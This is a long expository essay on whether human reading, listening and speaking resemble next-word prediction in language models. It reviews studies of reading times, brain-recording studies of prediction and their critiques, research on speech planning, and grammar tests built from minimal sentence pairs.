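Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between models and readers to memory. A model whose training text included Elvis Presley's birthplace will assign a high probability to *Tupelo* after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never knew this fact or have forgotten it. English-speaking children encounter at most about 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Names like *Tupelo* are much more predictable to models than to readers, and the difference is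 greater for larger models. Models trained on less text tend to fit reading times better.

The other advantage is short-term memory. A transformer has full access to every word in its context, even thousands of words later. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People predict them less well, and on a second reading they don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. This may be why the models of Scheibner and colleagues could benefit from text several pages back.

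The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, and Oh and Linzen call it preliminary. Some of the better evidence comes from changing the models. When researchers make a model rely more on recent words, or show it only the last few, its surprisal often matches human reading times more closely.

Memory is a less obvious explanation for the trouble people have with sentences such as "The old man the boat". Readers take "man" for a noun, get stuck at "the boat", and have to go back and reread "man" as a verb. Models give the surprising word a somewhat lower probability, but not nearly low enough to account for how long people take. Oh and Linzen suggest that models have the memory to keep several readings of a sentence open at once. Alternatively, repairing a misunderstood sentence may add time beyond the delay caused by failed prediction, in which case a model with human memory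 would still underestimate the delay.

### Human-like layers inside large models

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) argues that the earlier studies should not have relied only on a model's final next-word probabilities. A model calculates these probabilities in a series of steps called layers. Kuribayashi and colleagues converted the numbers from each intermediate layer into next-word probabilities, as if the calculation had stopped there. They did this for 21 open models with between 14 million and 66 billion weights, and compared the results with 15 sets of human data.

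The final layer often gave the worst fit to reading times. When the researchers used each model's best layer instead, larger models generally matched the human data as well as smaller ones or better. In the billion-weight models they checked, typically about 80% of the inner layers beat the best previous final-layer score in the same model family, so a few lucky matches can't explain the result, even though larger models have more layers to choose from.

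Larger models still did worse, even at their best layer, on one set of data from the Maze task, in which people must choose between two possible next words. They also remained a poorer match in several of the 13 languages tested.

The finding is easier to reconcile with Oh and Linzen's explanation than the paper's title suggests. The layers that matched eye movements and self-paced reading were usually early ones, which use less context and make predictions similar to those of a simple model that uses only the previous word. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that this is because readers have limited working memory. Both papers therefore support the idea that people predict words from much less context than a large model uses for its final output.

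Later layers matched Maze times better, which suggests that people use more of the context when the task forces them to choose a continuation. Ordinary reading doesn't require that choice. Even in the Maze task, people pick from two options they are given, while a speaker has to come up with the words.

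## What brain recordings show about prediction while listening

Reading times only show a delay once a word has appeared. Brain recordings also cover the moments before the word, so in principle researchers could use them to detect a prediction in advance.

If predictive coding is right and the brain learns from its prediction errors, researchers should be able to detect many predictions in brain recordings. Antonello (2026) notes in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* that the theory appeals to neuroscientists partly because neural networks learn in a similar way.

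The classic evidence comes from electrodes on the scalp, which record a larger response about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word than after an expected one. For example, the response is larger after "trombone" in "She stirred her coffee with a trombone" than it would be after "spoon". This response, called the N400, also varies with much smaller differences in predictability, and the review *Linguistics and human brain* reports that surprisal reliably predicts it. But like reading times, the N400 comes after the word, so it could also reflect the extra work of fitting an unexpected word into the sentence.

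### How to look for a word in brain activity

To find a prediction before the word arrives, researchers use an encoding model, which estimates brain activity from a numerical description of a word. It takes three steps:

1. Give each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program called GloVe calculates vectors from which words occur near each other in a large collection of text, so "monkey" and "ape" get similar ones.
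2. Find the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the activity at one electrode, at one moment relative to the start of the word. This is a regression. With 50 numbers per word, the formula is: activity ≈ b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀, where the x's are the word's numbers and the regression chooses b and the w's.
3. Use the formula to estimate the activity for words that the regression has not seen, and calculate the correlation between the estimates and the real recordings. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

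In an invented example, each word's vector has only two entries, x₁ for animals and x₂ for food. "Monkey" is (0.9, 0.1) and "cookie" is (0.1, 0.9). If the regression gives the formula 0.5 + 2x₁ − x₂, the estimated activity is 2.2 for "monkey" and −0.2 for "cookie". If the electrode is also more active for other animal words than for other food words, the correlation between estimated and recorded activity will be positive.

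The researchers repeat this for every electrode and for many moments before and after the start of the word. A positive correlation shortly after "monkey" is unsurprising, since the listener has just heard the word. If the correlation is already positive half a second before the word starts, the brain seems to have been expecting it.

### Nine patients and a podcast

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reports such early correlations. The researchers first measured how well people could predict upcoming words when asked to. Fifty people read the transcript of a half-hour podcast, seeing ten words at a time and typing a guess for the next one. On average they guessed 28% of its 5,113 words correctly, while always guessing "the" would have scored 6%.

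The words that people predicted well were mostly the ones that GPT-2 predicted well. The share of people who guessed a word and the probability GPT-2 gave it had a correlation of 0.79. When GPT-2 had only two words of context instead of a hundred or more, the correlation fell to 0.46. GPT-2's top guess was right for about 36% of the words. That was better than the average participant, but no better than the most common guess among all fifty participants, which was right for about 37%.

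This experiment doesn't show that people predict words when nobody asks them to, so the researchers also recorded brain activity from nine epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their heads as they listened to the podcast. At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, the researchers could reliably estimate the activity from the words' GloVe vectors. The estimates were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but they were already above chance 800 milliseconds before it began, when the patient was typically hearing a word two or three places earlier.

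With GPT-2's vectors, the match was above chance up to four seconds before the word. This is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems, because GPT-2 calculates a word's vector from the preceding words as well as the word itself, so the vector contains information about what the patient has just heard.

GloVe vectors could cause a milder form of the same problem, because neighbouring words often have similar vectors. Goldstein and colleagues therefore gave each word a random vector that identified the word but carried no other information. The early signal remained, even after they removed word pairs that occurred more than once. The vectors of the previous and upcoming words together also gave better estimates than the previous word's vector alone.

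Goldstein and colleagues' most persuasive test used cases where GPT-2 guessed the next word wrong. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's top guess was "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Across such cases, patients' brain activity matched GPT-2's guess before the next word was spoken, and matched the actual word after they heard it. The researchers concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, constantly predicts the next word.

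### Signs of prediction in a sound file

The chain rule also works backwards, which is a problem for these experiments because a word can reveal the one before it. In a detective story, "Holmes" makes it likely that the previous word was "Sherlock". A regression given the vector for "Holmes" can therefore estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock" while the listener is hearing "Sherlock". The result would look as if the brain had predicted "Holmes", even if it had not.

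*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the analysis on things that cannot predict. The study started with recordings of three people who had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The recordings were made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They showed both supposed signs of prediction, an early signal for the upcoming word and a stronger one when the word was predictable.

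They then replaced the brain data with the vector of whatever word was playing at each moment, and later with the sound, measured as overall loudness and strength in eight frequency bands. Both signs appeared again, including when the researchers used Goldstein's podcast. A sound file doesn't predict upcoming words, so finding these signs in brain data isn't enough to show that the brain does.

Goldstein's precautions don't solve the problem. Schönmann and colleagues removed repeated word pairs, and random vectors could still estimate the sound before a word. They also subtracted from each vector everything that the previous word's vector could predict, but this changes only the vectors, not the recording. As long as the new vector still identifies "Holmes", the regression can relearn which sounds tend to come before that name. The wrong guesses may have a similar explanation. GPT-2 predicted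 "ocean" from the words the patient had just heard, so the vector for "ocean" contains information about those words.

Recordings from another 27 people fit this account. They listened to computer-generated speech that the experimenters had altered to weaken the links between neighbouring sounds. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain data. However, each person heard less than a tenth as many words as the Holmes listeners, so there may have been too little data to detect the advantage in the brain.

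One reviewer asked whether picking up on such regularities is itself prediction. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a spectrogram, a picture of the sound, contains the same regularities but doesn't anticipate anything. They propose that an early brain signal should count as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger than the signal the same analysis finds in the sound. Goldstein's results don't meet this standard, because the podcast's sound produced higher correlations than the patients' brain recordings did. But brain recordings are much noisier than a sound file, so a brain that was predicting could still fail the test. Schönmann and colleagues don't rule out that the brain predicts.

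### An early signal unlike the later one

*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2024) also reached a sceptical conclusion, but by a different route. The team analysed the Holmes recordings and those from Goldstein's patients, and subtracted from each word's vector whatever it shared with the eight preceding words, or about two seconds of speech. The early signal hardly changed, so they concluded that similarities between neighbouring vectors could not explain it.

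The two critiques disagree, although Jakub Szewczyk co-wrote both. Azizpour and colleagues consider the early signal real because it survives the subtraction. Schönmann and colleagues found that the early signal in a sound file survives a similar subtraction, so a signal's survival alone doesn't show that it comes from anything beyond the regularities of language. Their argument seems stronger on this point, though they removed only the influence of the previous word, not of the previous eight.

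Azizpour and colleagues had a separate reason to doubt that the early signal was a prediction. If the brain activates "monkey" in advance, one might expect that activity to resemble its response when the word arrives. They fitted an encoding model to activity about 300 milliseconds after words began and used the same weights to estimate earlier activity. The weights worked for at most about 400 milliseconds before the word, a much shorter period than the early signal covered. Most of the early signal remained after they removed everything the early activity shared with the later activity.

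A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that the brain doesn't have to represent an expectation the same way it represents a heard word. A listener might expect some kind of animal, or several words with different probabilities, and the brain could represent either differently from the sound and meaning of "monkey". The researchers agreed that their comparison rules out only the possibility that the brain's response to a word also appears before the word is heard.

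The researchers put more weight on another test, in which they added the next word's vector to the current word's vector. If the brain represented the next word in almost any form that a regression can detect, this should have improved the estimates when the current word began. The estimates improved only about 250 milliseconds later, when the next word had usually started. Adding the previous word's vector helped immediately. It isn't clear how this fits with the early signal, where the next word's vector did predict activity before that word began. The reviewers also wanted significance tests and a longer context for the language model, which the researchers promised for a revised version.

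The result also conflicts with an earlier study that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of 304 people listening to stories. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) reported that adding upcoming words improved the estimates. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the method. Functional MRI tracks slow changes linked to blood flow, and each measurement in the 2023 study covered about a second and a half of speech. The measurements may therefore reflect expectations about where a story is going, which a listener could have without predicting any particular word.

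### Why better predictors resemble the brain more closely

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues at MIT compared 43 neural networks with brain recordings of people reading and listening. The McGovern Institute's *Artificial intelligence sheds light on how the brain processes language* (2021) reports that the models that best predicted the next word also best matched brain activity and reading times. Performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. Evelina Fedorenko, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American, in *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes Ne-*, that brains and models may share the objective of building representations that are good for prediction. The match was noticeably worse for longer texts.

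A reanalysis by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues found a flaw in how the study tested its encoding models. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken close together look alike. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled their data before splitting it into fitting and testing sets, so many test scans had near-duplicates in the fitting set. When the reanalysis tested on unbroken stretches of data, the link between next-word prediction and brain fit essentially disappeared.

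Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study, agrees with this criticism in *Open reviews* (2025) but warns against applying it to the whole field. He points out that the podcast study used unbroken stretches of data, and that other researchers have found the link in much larger samples, including fMRI recordings of 100 people. His reply answers the criticism about shuffling, but Schönmann's objection applies even to correctly divided data.

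Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found the link too, and they doubt that it says anything about the brain's objective. They scanned five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They then collected 97 sets of vectors from language models, translation programs and other language software, and measured how well each set could estimate the brain activity. They compared this brain fit with three other properties:

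| Property of a set of vectors | Correlation with brain fit |
|---|---|
| How well it predicts the next word | 0.847 |
| How well it can reproduce the other sets in general | 0.864 |
| How well it can reproduce vectors from an English-to-German translation program | 0.780 |

If a match with brain recordings showed that the brain's objective is next-word prediction, the last row would suggest that the listeners' brains were translating the podcasts into German, which none of them spoke fluently. Antonello and Huth offer a simpler explanation for the match. Predicting words well requires information about grammar, topic and what each pronoun refers to, and so does translating them. A brain that understands speech will represent much of the same information whether or not it is trying to predict anything.

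They also found that GPT-2's ninth layer fitted brain activity best, even though the last of its 12 layers is the best at predicting the next word. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no additional activity in any language area. If the brain were representing next-word predictions like GPT-2's, adding that layer should have explained more activity in at least one of those areas. Kuribayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in reading times, where inner layers often gave a better fit than the final one.

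A defender of predictive coding can answer that the brain predicts ideas rather than words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but want its supporters to say which results would count against it. They accept that fMRI may be too slow and coarse to detect word predictions, and they don't regard their findings as evidence against predictive coding itself.

### From listening to speaking

None of these critics disputes that predictable words are easier to process. The Bernstein Network's *Human brain and AI both work with predictions* describes a study led by Patrick Krauss and Achim Schilling that again found weaker brain responses to more probable words during natural listening. This agrees with findings from the N400 and reading times, and it doesn't depend on detecting brain activity specific to a word before the listener hears it. The study also found that activity rose before words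 began, which the researchers interpreted as prediction. This is weaker evidence that the brain had a particular word ready, since the rise could also reflect attention or the processing of earlier words.

If listeners predict, they may not do it the way a language model does. ESI (2026), a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt, reports work with New York University and Zhejiang University in which the syntax of a sentence limited when and how far the brain predicted. The researchers link this to limited working memory and reject the description of the brain as a "next-word-prediction" machine. A language model predicts at every position, whether or not a phrase has just ended.

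Antonello points out that encoding models only measure correlations, and calls for experiments that test causes. Such experiments will probably be needed to find out whether the brain prepares specific words. Even if they clearly showed that listeners predict words, they would not prove the parity argument's claim about speech, because a listener is trying to follow words that someone else has chosen. When researchers recorded brain activity in both people in a conversation, its match with a word peaked before the word in the speaker and after it in the listener. The speaker's early activity could be planning, which does not require guessing what anyone will say.

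## How people plan and produce speech

The parity argument assumes that people choose each word based on the words before it. Most psychologists who study speech instead think that a speaker starts with a message and then finds words for it, an account that goes back to Willem Levelt's book *Speaking* (1989). Wheeldon and Konopka (2023), in *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production*, write that Levelt's scheme has heavily influenced every cognitive model of speaking.

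### From a message to a spoken sentence

Suppose Ana sees a woman give a book to a man and wants to tell a friend about it. She goes through four stages:

1. Message. Ana has in mind a woman, a man, a book and a transfer, along with who gave and who received. The message also includes when this happened and what she wants to emphasise, but its parts have no order yet.
2. Words and structure. The parts of the message activate entries in her mental dictionary. These entries, called lemmas, contain a word's grammar but not its sound. *Give* and *donate* might both become active. *Give* would let her say "gave the man a book" or "gave a book to the man", while *donate* needs the "to". She settles on *give*, makes the woman the subject and puts the words in order.
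3. Sound form. She retrieves the sounds of the words and groups them into syllables, which don't always match the words. "Gave a" comes out as "gay-va".
4. Articulation. Her brain turns the syllables into movements of the lips, tongue and larynx.

The stages overlap, so Ana can say "The woman" while she is still choosing a verb. Speakers can work out much of the wording, and sometimes part of the message, while talking.

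Some of the evidence for separate stages comes from experiments in which people name a picture with a word printed over it. They take longer to name a cat if the word is similar in meaning, such as "dog", and less time if it is similar in sound, such as "cap". This pattern makes sense if speakers choose a word before they retrieve its sounds.

This is a little like a language model scoring many tokens at once, since several words seem to be active before the speaker says one. But "dog" is a candidate because it almost fits the picture, and there are no previous words to make it likely. Wheeldon and Konopka also cite a meta-analysis that found the existing experiments can't settle whether the candidates compete.

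### Lashley's argument and slips of the tongue

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought of speech as a chain in which each word triggers the next. Karl Lashley argued against this in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951). The sound "right" can be a direction, a legal claim or the verb "write", and different words follow it in each case, so the sound alone can't determine what comes next. Lashley also pointed out that pianists move their fingers too fast for the feeling of one movement to set off the next. He concluded that something other than the individual words must control their order. *Utterance planning under message uncertainty* (Gussow and MacDonald, 2023) still cites him for the point that speaking, like any other action, requires an internal plan.

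Lashley's argument about "right" works well against Shannon's word-pair model, where only the last word matters. It is much weaker against a modern language model, which uses the whole context and can easily distinguish "turn right" from "the right to vote".

Slips of the tongue are harder to explain if speakers don't plan ahead. *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (Krasa, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who means to say "crushing blow" and says "blushing crow". The speaker has swapped the "cr" of the first word with the "bl" of the second. "Blow" must therefore have been active already when the speaker began the first word, which wouldn't happen if people chose each word only after saying the one before it.

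The linguist Victoria Fromkin collected many such errors, including "a meeting arathon" for "an eating marathon". The speaker changed "an" to "a" to fit "meeting", a word that isn't in the intended sentence, so the choice of article must have come after the "m" moved. The speaker in the café example likewise chose an article to fit the drink.

Merrill Garrett, whose work Levelt built on, noticed that in slips of the tongue, words tend to swap over longer distances than sounds do. A word can swap with another several words away, usually one that is the same part of speech, as in "put the oven in the cake". Sounds mostly swap between nearby words. This suggests that speakers choose words further in advance than they prepare the sounds.

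Slips of the tongue are rare, and collections contain only the ones somebody noticed, so we can't infer from them how much of an ordinary sentence is ready when the speaker begins. Slips are also compatible with some next-word predictors, because a system could represent a later word internally before producing it, as some language models do with rhymes.

### How far ahead speakers plan

Psychologists have long disagreed about how people begin a sentence such as "The thief is stealing the painting". On the word-by-word view, a speaker can think of the thief, find the word "thief" and start talking before thinking about the stealing and then the painting. On the structure-first view, the speaker works out who is doing what to whom before looking for any of the words.

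The word-by-word view sounds more like next-token prediction, but the resemblance is limited. Even on this view, the speaker says "painting" because they are talking about a painting, not because the word is likely to follow "stealing the".

Researchers often measure planning scope by timing how long people take to start speaking. If a change near the end of a sentence delays the first word, the speaker must have prepared something about the end. People take longer to start saying "the cone and the grape" than "the cone above the grape", even though both have the same number of words. This is probably because "the cone and the grape" is a single unit with two objects in it, so speakers prepare more of it in advance. *Assessing the Utility of Predicted Brain Age for Explaining Variability*, a study of language in older adults, used this difference as a measure of planning scope.

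Eye movements give some support to the word-by-word view. *Semantic processing during continuous speech production* notes that people naming two objects usually look at the first for 500 to 700 milliseconds before looking at the second. They seem to take the objects one at a time instead of studying both before preparing a name.

Both views may be right some of the time. Wheeldon and Konopka suggest that speakers plan more or less of a sentence in advance depending on the conditions. For example, people plan less when they are under time pressure or have something else to think about.

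Speakers can also start talking before they have a complete message. In *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation*, Brown-Schmidt and Konopka tracked people's eyes while they described objects in their own words. Speakers usually say "the small horse" because there is a bigger horse nearby, so the moment they look at the bigger horse is a clue to when "small" became part of the message. In both experiments, speakers could add new information after they started talking and still speak fluently.

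Gussow and MacDonald showed 66 students two pairs of pictures and waited 2.2 seconds before marking the pair to name with a grey background. In some trials, one object appeared in both pairs, so students knew from the start that they would have to name it. They named that object first about two times in three, and they started speaking sooner when they did. The pictures in each pair circled around each other, so a habit of naming the object on the left first doesn't explain the result. Gussow and MacDonald compare this to someone who knows they want salad but is undecided about the main course, and says "salad" while thinking about the rest.

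This is good evidence that people improvise, and that they may choose the beginning of a sentence because it is the only part they are sure of. But the students were sure of part of the message, and were expressing that rather than continuing a string of words.

The most detailed recent test asked whether speakers think about the end of a sentence before they begin. Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, showed 51 English speakers 64 pictures of simple events, such as a tailor cutting a dress. Each picture came in four versions:

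| What the picture showed | Expected sentence |
|---|---|
| One plain dress | "The tailor is cutting the dress" |
| One dress with sleeves | "The tailor is cutting the dress" |
| Two dresses of different lengths | "The tailor is cutting the long dress" |
| Two dresses, one with sleeves | "The tailor is cutting the dress with sleeves" |

In English, the dress comes last in the sentence, and neither "tailor" nor "cutting" depends on its length or sleeves. A speaker working strictly from left to right could therefore ignore these details until after saying "The tailor is cutting".

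Konopka found that speakers paid attention to the dress before they spoke. Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, they looked less at the tailor if there were two dresses. They began speaking after about two seconds on average, but took 156 milliseconds longer when the second dress meant they would need to specify which one they were talking about.

Some of this delay may have come from looking at a more complicated picture. Sleeves delayed speech by a similar 150 milliseconds, even though speakers had no reason to mention them when there was only one dress. However, speakers hardly ever looked at the extra dress early on. Their eye movements also varied with the length of the final item and how hard it was to name, which is difficult to explain by visual clutter alone.

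Speakers don't seem to have planned the final phrase in detail. Phrases like "with sleeves" averaged nearly five syllables and words like "long" about one and a half, but the extra delay when there were two dresses was about the same for both. When a long phrase was coming and the object's name was also long, speakers tended to keep looking at the tailor. Konopka concludes that they noted early on that the dress would need a longer description and left the details for later.

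A picture also gives speakers a complete message all at once, which conversation rarely does. People may plan less of a sentence when they are still deciding what to say.

### What neurons show before a word

Reaction times and eye movements show planning only indirectly. Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, recorded 272 individual neurons in five people who produced 4,263 words while awake during brain surgery. The surgeons were implanting electrodes to treat other conditions and had to pass through a part of the left prefrontal cortex involved in planning words. Participants had to come up with the words themselves instead of repeating what they had just heard.

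Nearly half of the neurons reflected the sounds of a word during the half-second before the person said it. Khanna and colleagues trained a program to identify parts of the upcoming word from the neurons' activity, and measured when it did best:

| Part of the upcoming word | Best decoding before speech |
|---|---|
| Whether it had a prefix or suffix, such as "re-" or "-ed" | 405 milliseconds |
| Its individual sounds | 195 milliseconds |
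| Its syllables | 70 milliseconds |

Levelt's account predicts this order, since the speaker has to know the parts of a word before retrieving its sounds, and needs the sounds before grouping them into syllables. The times are rough, and the standard error for syllables was 62 milliseconds, almost as large as the estimate.

This early signal can be part of a plan, unlike the one in studies of listening. To check that the neurons weren't just responding to the previous word, Khanna and colleagues also left out cases where that word contained the same sound, and the program still worked.

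Three of the participants also listened to words. Only 10 of the 126 neurons recorded from them were selective for sounds in both listening and planning, and Khanna and colleagues couldn't use the activity during listening to identify the sounds of planned words. At least in this part of the brain, studying how people process the words they hear may reveal little about how they prepare their own. But the researchers didn't test how speakers choose words for their meaning or arrange them in sentences, which is the subject of the parity argument's main claim.

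Krasa and colleagues studied how much speech the brain prepares at once in two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had severely affected their ability to speak. Both had electrodes in their brains as part of a trial to restore communication. The participants listened to nonsense words such as "kahnahsh", waited for a signal and then tried to say them. During the wait, the researchers could identify all three consonants from activity in the premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements.

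The brain seemed to build these plans out of reusable parts. For "kahnahsh", the activity was roughly a sum:

activity ≈ (K in first place) + (N in second place) + (SH in third place)

With four consonants and three places, 12 such patterns, one for each consonant in each place, are enough for 64 nonsense words, including ones the person has never said. This formula is a simplification. It explained 57% of the variation in one participant's premotor cortex recordings when they were averaged over attempts, but only 13% in recordings of single attempts.

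The plan mostly stopped at the end of the first word. One participant, known as T12, prepared to say "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" in various orders. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the decoder scored 0.75 for the first word, 0.55 for the second and 0.48 for the third. Only the first score was reliably above chance.

They then gave T12 the same four syllables as either one word or two. The last two syllables were easier to decode during the wait when they belonged to the same word as the first two. The limit therefore depended on where the word ended, not just on the number of sounds.

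A defender of the parity argument could reasonably cite this result, because it shows part of the brain preparing speech roughly one word at a time. But T12 had already heard all three words and was waiting to repeat them, so she must have been holding the later ones somewhere else. Krasa and colleagues cite evidence that another area represents whole sentences, as well as older experiments in which each additional word delayed the start of speech by about 10 milliseconds. T12's illness may also have made her pause between words, which would make planning one word at a time more natural. The result covers only the last step before speaking, so it doesn't show how she would have chosen her words in a conversation.

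### Barenholtz's case for autoregressive speech

Elan Barenholtz of Florida Atlantic University thinks that human language works much more like a language model than Levelt's account suggests. His theory is that language is "autogenerative", meaning that the patterns in a stretch of language are enough to produce a suitable continuation, and that people use these patterns autoregressively. A talk announced as the Wolfram Institute's *Nature's Memory* describes this as "non-Markovian" autoregression, meaning that each step depends on a long history, not just the current state.

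Barenholtz's main argument is that language models can do it. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), he asks readers to imagine clay tablets in an unknown script, and an algorithm that correctly works out the right side of each tablet from the left. The algorithm knows nothing about what the symbols refer to. A language model, he argues, has learned to talk in the same way, from the relations between words alone. In a conversation with Thoughtforms Life, he describes his realisation that "language just continues itself" and doesn't need a model of the world. (He adds there that "prediction" isn't really the right term, because the system is continuing a sequence and not guessing at some outside fact.)

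He proposes only that the brain "too may exploit the structure" that language models have shown to exist (quoted in Bishop and Cowley, 2026, *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*). He doesn't claim that the brain is literally a language model.

Barenholtz also appeals to everyday experience. "We begin sentences without knowing how they will end," he writes, and we sometimes have to back out of a sentence that has gone wrong. *LLMs and the Brain*, the summary of one of his lectures, adds evidence from psychology and neuroscience. For instance, recent words and events influence people more than earlier ones, and can do so even when people don't remember them.

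The experience of starting a sentence without knowing its end fits the planning experiments, in which Gussow and MacDonald's students did the same. But a speaker can have a message before choosing all the words, just as someone can set off for the station before deciding which streets to take.

The argument from language models is weaker than it looks, because a method that can produce language need not be the one people use. The device in the café produced the same orders as the speaker without deciding on a drink. The patterns that models learn also came from people. With enough data, a program could learn to continue a trail of footprints in the snow, but the person who made the trail was probably just walking home, not working out where the next footprint usually goes.

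Bishop and Cowley make a similar objection, although they like much of the theory and use it to develop their own view of language. They argue that Barenholtz has described an archive of what people have said and written, rather than the act of speaking. In their view, the patterns in the archive can't by themselves explain even a remark as simple as "boo" to a goose.

In *Natural language processing models reveal neural dynamics of human conversation*, Cai, Hadjinicolaou and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity in 14 epilepsy patients while they chatted with an experimenter, in most cases for about an hour. GPT-2's internal activity matched brain activity about as well during speaking as during listening. At the recording sites with a reliable match, the correlations averaged 0.12 for speaking and 0.10 for listening. But BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both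 sides, matched at least as many sites. So, as with the translation program in Antonello and Huth's study, a match with the brain doesn't show that the brain chooses the next word from the previous ones.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as context. If context includes only the words so far, the theory can't explain the results of Konopka's experiment. Speakers who had said "The tailor is cutting the" had used the same words whichever version of the picture they saw, but what they said next depended on the picture. When it showed two dresses, they left out the distinguishing detail in only 78 of nearly 1,100 sentences. When it showed one dress, they usually didn't add any such detail.

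Barenholtz can answer that the context also includes what people see and do. Bishop and Cowley say his theory describes a loop in which language, images, perception and movement all influence each other. This broader context makes the theory much more plausible, but also much closer to Levelt's. If the context includes both what Ana has seen and what she wants to tell her friend, then it contains her message.

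### A model that predicts words from a message

In 2006, Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock built a model that combines next-word prediction with a message. As Wheeldon and Konopka describe it, one part of the model stores the message and links each concept to a role, such as the one who acts or the one acted on. A separate part, a small neural network, handles word order. It has information about which roles are in the message, but not about which people or things fill them.

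To say "The cowboy caught the bull", the model goes through these steps:

1. The message links the cowboy to the role of the one who acts and the bull to the role of the one acted on. It gives the cowboy's role more weight.
2. The word-order network predicts that the sentence will start with "the".
3. The network next expects a noun for the role with the most weight, and the message supplies "cowboy".
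4. The network carries its internal state forward and expects a verb. The message supplies the action, and the process continues until "bull".

If the bull's role has more weight, the same process produces "The bull was caught by the cowboy".

The network learns word order by predicting the next word in other people's sentences, much as a base model does in pretraining. Unlike a base model, it also receives the sentences' meanings during training, just as a child can often see what a parent is talking about.

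This could explain why people tend to repeat sentence structures. In an experiment by Bock (1986), people heard and repeated a sentence such as "The wealthy widow gave the Mercedes to the church". They were then more likely to describe an unrelated picture with "The man is reading a story to the boy" than with "The man is reading the boy a story". In Chang's model, each sentence slightly changes the connections in the network, which makes the same structure more likely next time.

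Wheeldon and Konopka describe an alternative to the next-word prediction account, a model by Reitter, Keller and Moore (2011) in which speakers repeat a structure because they have recently retrieved words and grammatical information from memory. It accounts for both brief and lasting effects without a network that learns by predicting words. Chang's model is therefore best seen as showing that speakers could use next-word prediction, not that they do.

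It is still the most helpful model for the parity argument, because it shows what a reasonable version of that argument would look like. The network learns by predicting words and helps produce sentences one word at a time. But without the message, nothing would make it produce "cowboy" instead of "rabbit".

### Which version of the premise survives

Speakers often start with an incomplete message and work out the details while talking, rather than preparing complete sentences and then reading them out. But they almost certainly don't choose each word only from the words before it. That wouldn't explain why they describe what they see, or why slips contain sounds from words that haven't come up yet.

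Some of the wording may also come from habit. Researchers Nielsen and Christiansen, quoted in SciTechDaily, point out that many of the most common three- and four-word sequences, such as "can I have a", aren't complete grammatical phrases. If speakers store such sequences as units, one part could bring up the rest with very little planning. This would be fairly close to what the parity argument describes, though the speaker would still have to want something before asking for it.

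A defensible version of the premise is that people produce words in order, that earlier words limit what can follow, and that a message guides the choice of words even when it is incomplete. One could call this next-token prediction with the message included in the context. That description would also fit a translation program, which receives a German sentence and writes an English one token by token. Like Ana, the program has a message before it produces the first word, but someone else chose what the German sentence would say, while Ana decided for herself to mention the book.

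## What grammar tests and learning experiments show

Slips of the tongue and planning times show what people do when they speak. Chomsky and many other linguists care more about what speakers know. They call this knowledge "competence" and its use on a given occasion "performance". Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance. Someone who says "a meeting arathon" instead of "an eating marathon" has made an error of performance, but still knows the correct words.

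Language models learn from performance, the sentences people actually write. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that this limits what linguists can learn from them about competence, the grammar in people's heads. If people's sentences are only a rough guide to that grammar, a program could learn to imitate the sentences very well without having anything like it.

This depends on there being a large gap between competence and performance. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that many linguists don't think the gap is large. One argument for a large gap is that nobody could learn grammar just from hearing sentences, but the success of language models puts that claim in doubt. Dupre accepts that a model could learn the right rules from ordinary text, though it would surprise him. Researchers can test whether a model has done so.

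### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Most grammar tests use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, give this example:

- Victoria finds this book.
- Victoria finds these book.

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both sentences begin with "Victoria finds", so only the last two words matter (ignoring the full stop). Suppose that in "Victoria finds this book" the model gives "this" a probability of 0.02 and then "book" 0.05, which multiply to 0.001. In "Victoria finds these book" it gives "these" 0.01 and then "book" 0.0001, which multiply to 0.000001. The grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable, so the model passes.

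Researchers use pairs because a probable sentence isn't the same as a grammatical one, as Chomsky argued in 1957. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this by splitting a sentence's probability into two parts:

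probability of sentence ≈ probability of the message × probability of this wording, given the message

Two wordings of the same message share the first part, so it cancels out when we compare them. If writers made a mistake in one sentence out of 100, and ten different mistakes were equally likely, the correct wording would be about 1,000 times as probable as any particular wrong one. The ratio would be the same for moons and for books.

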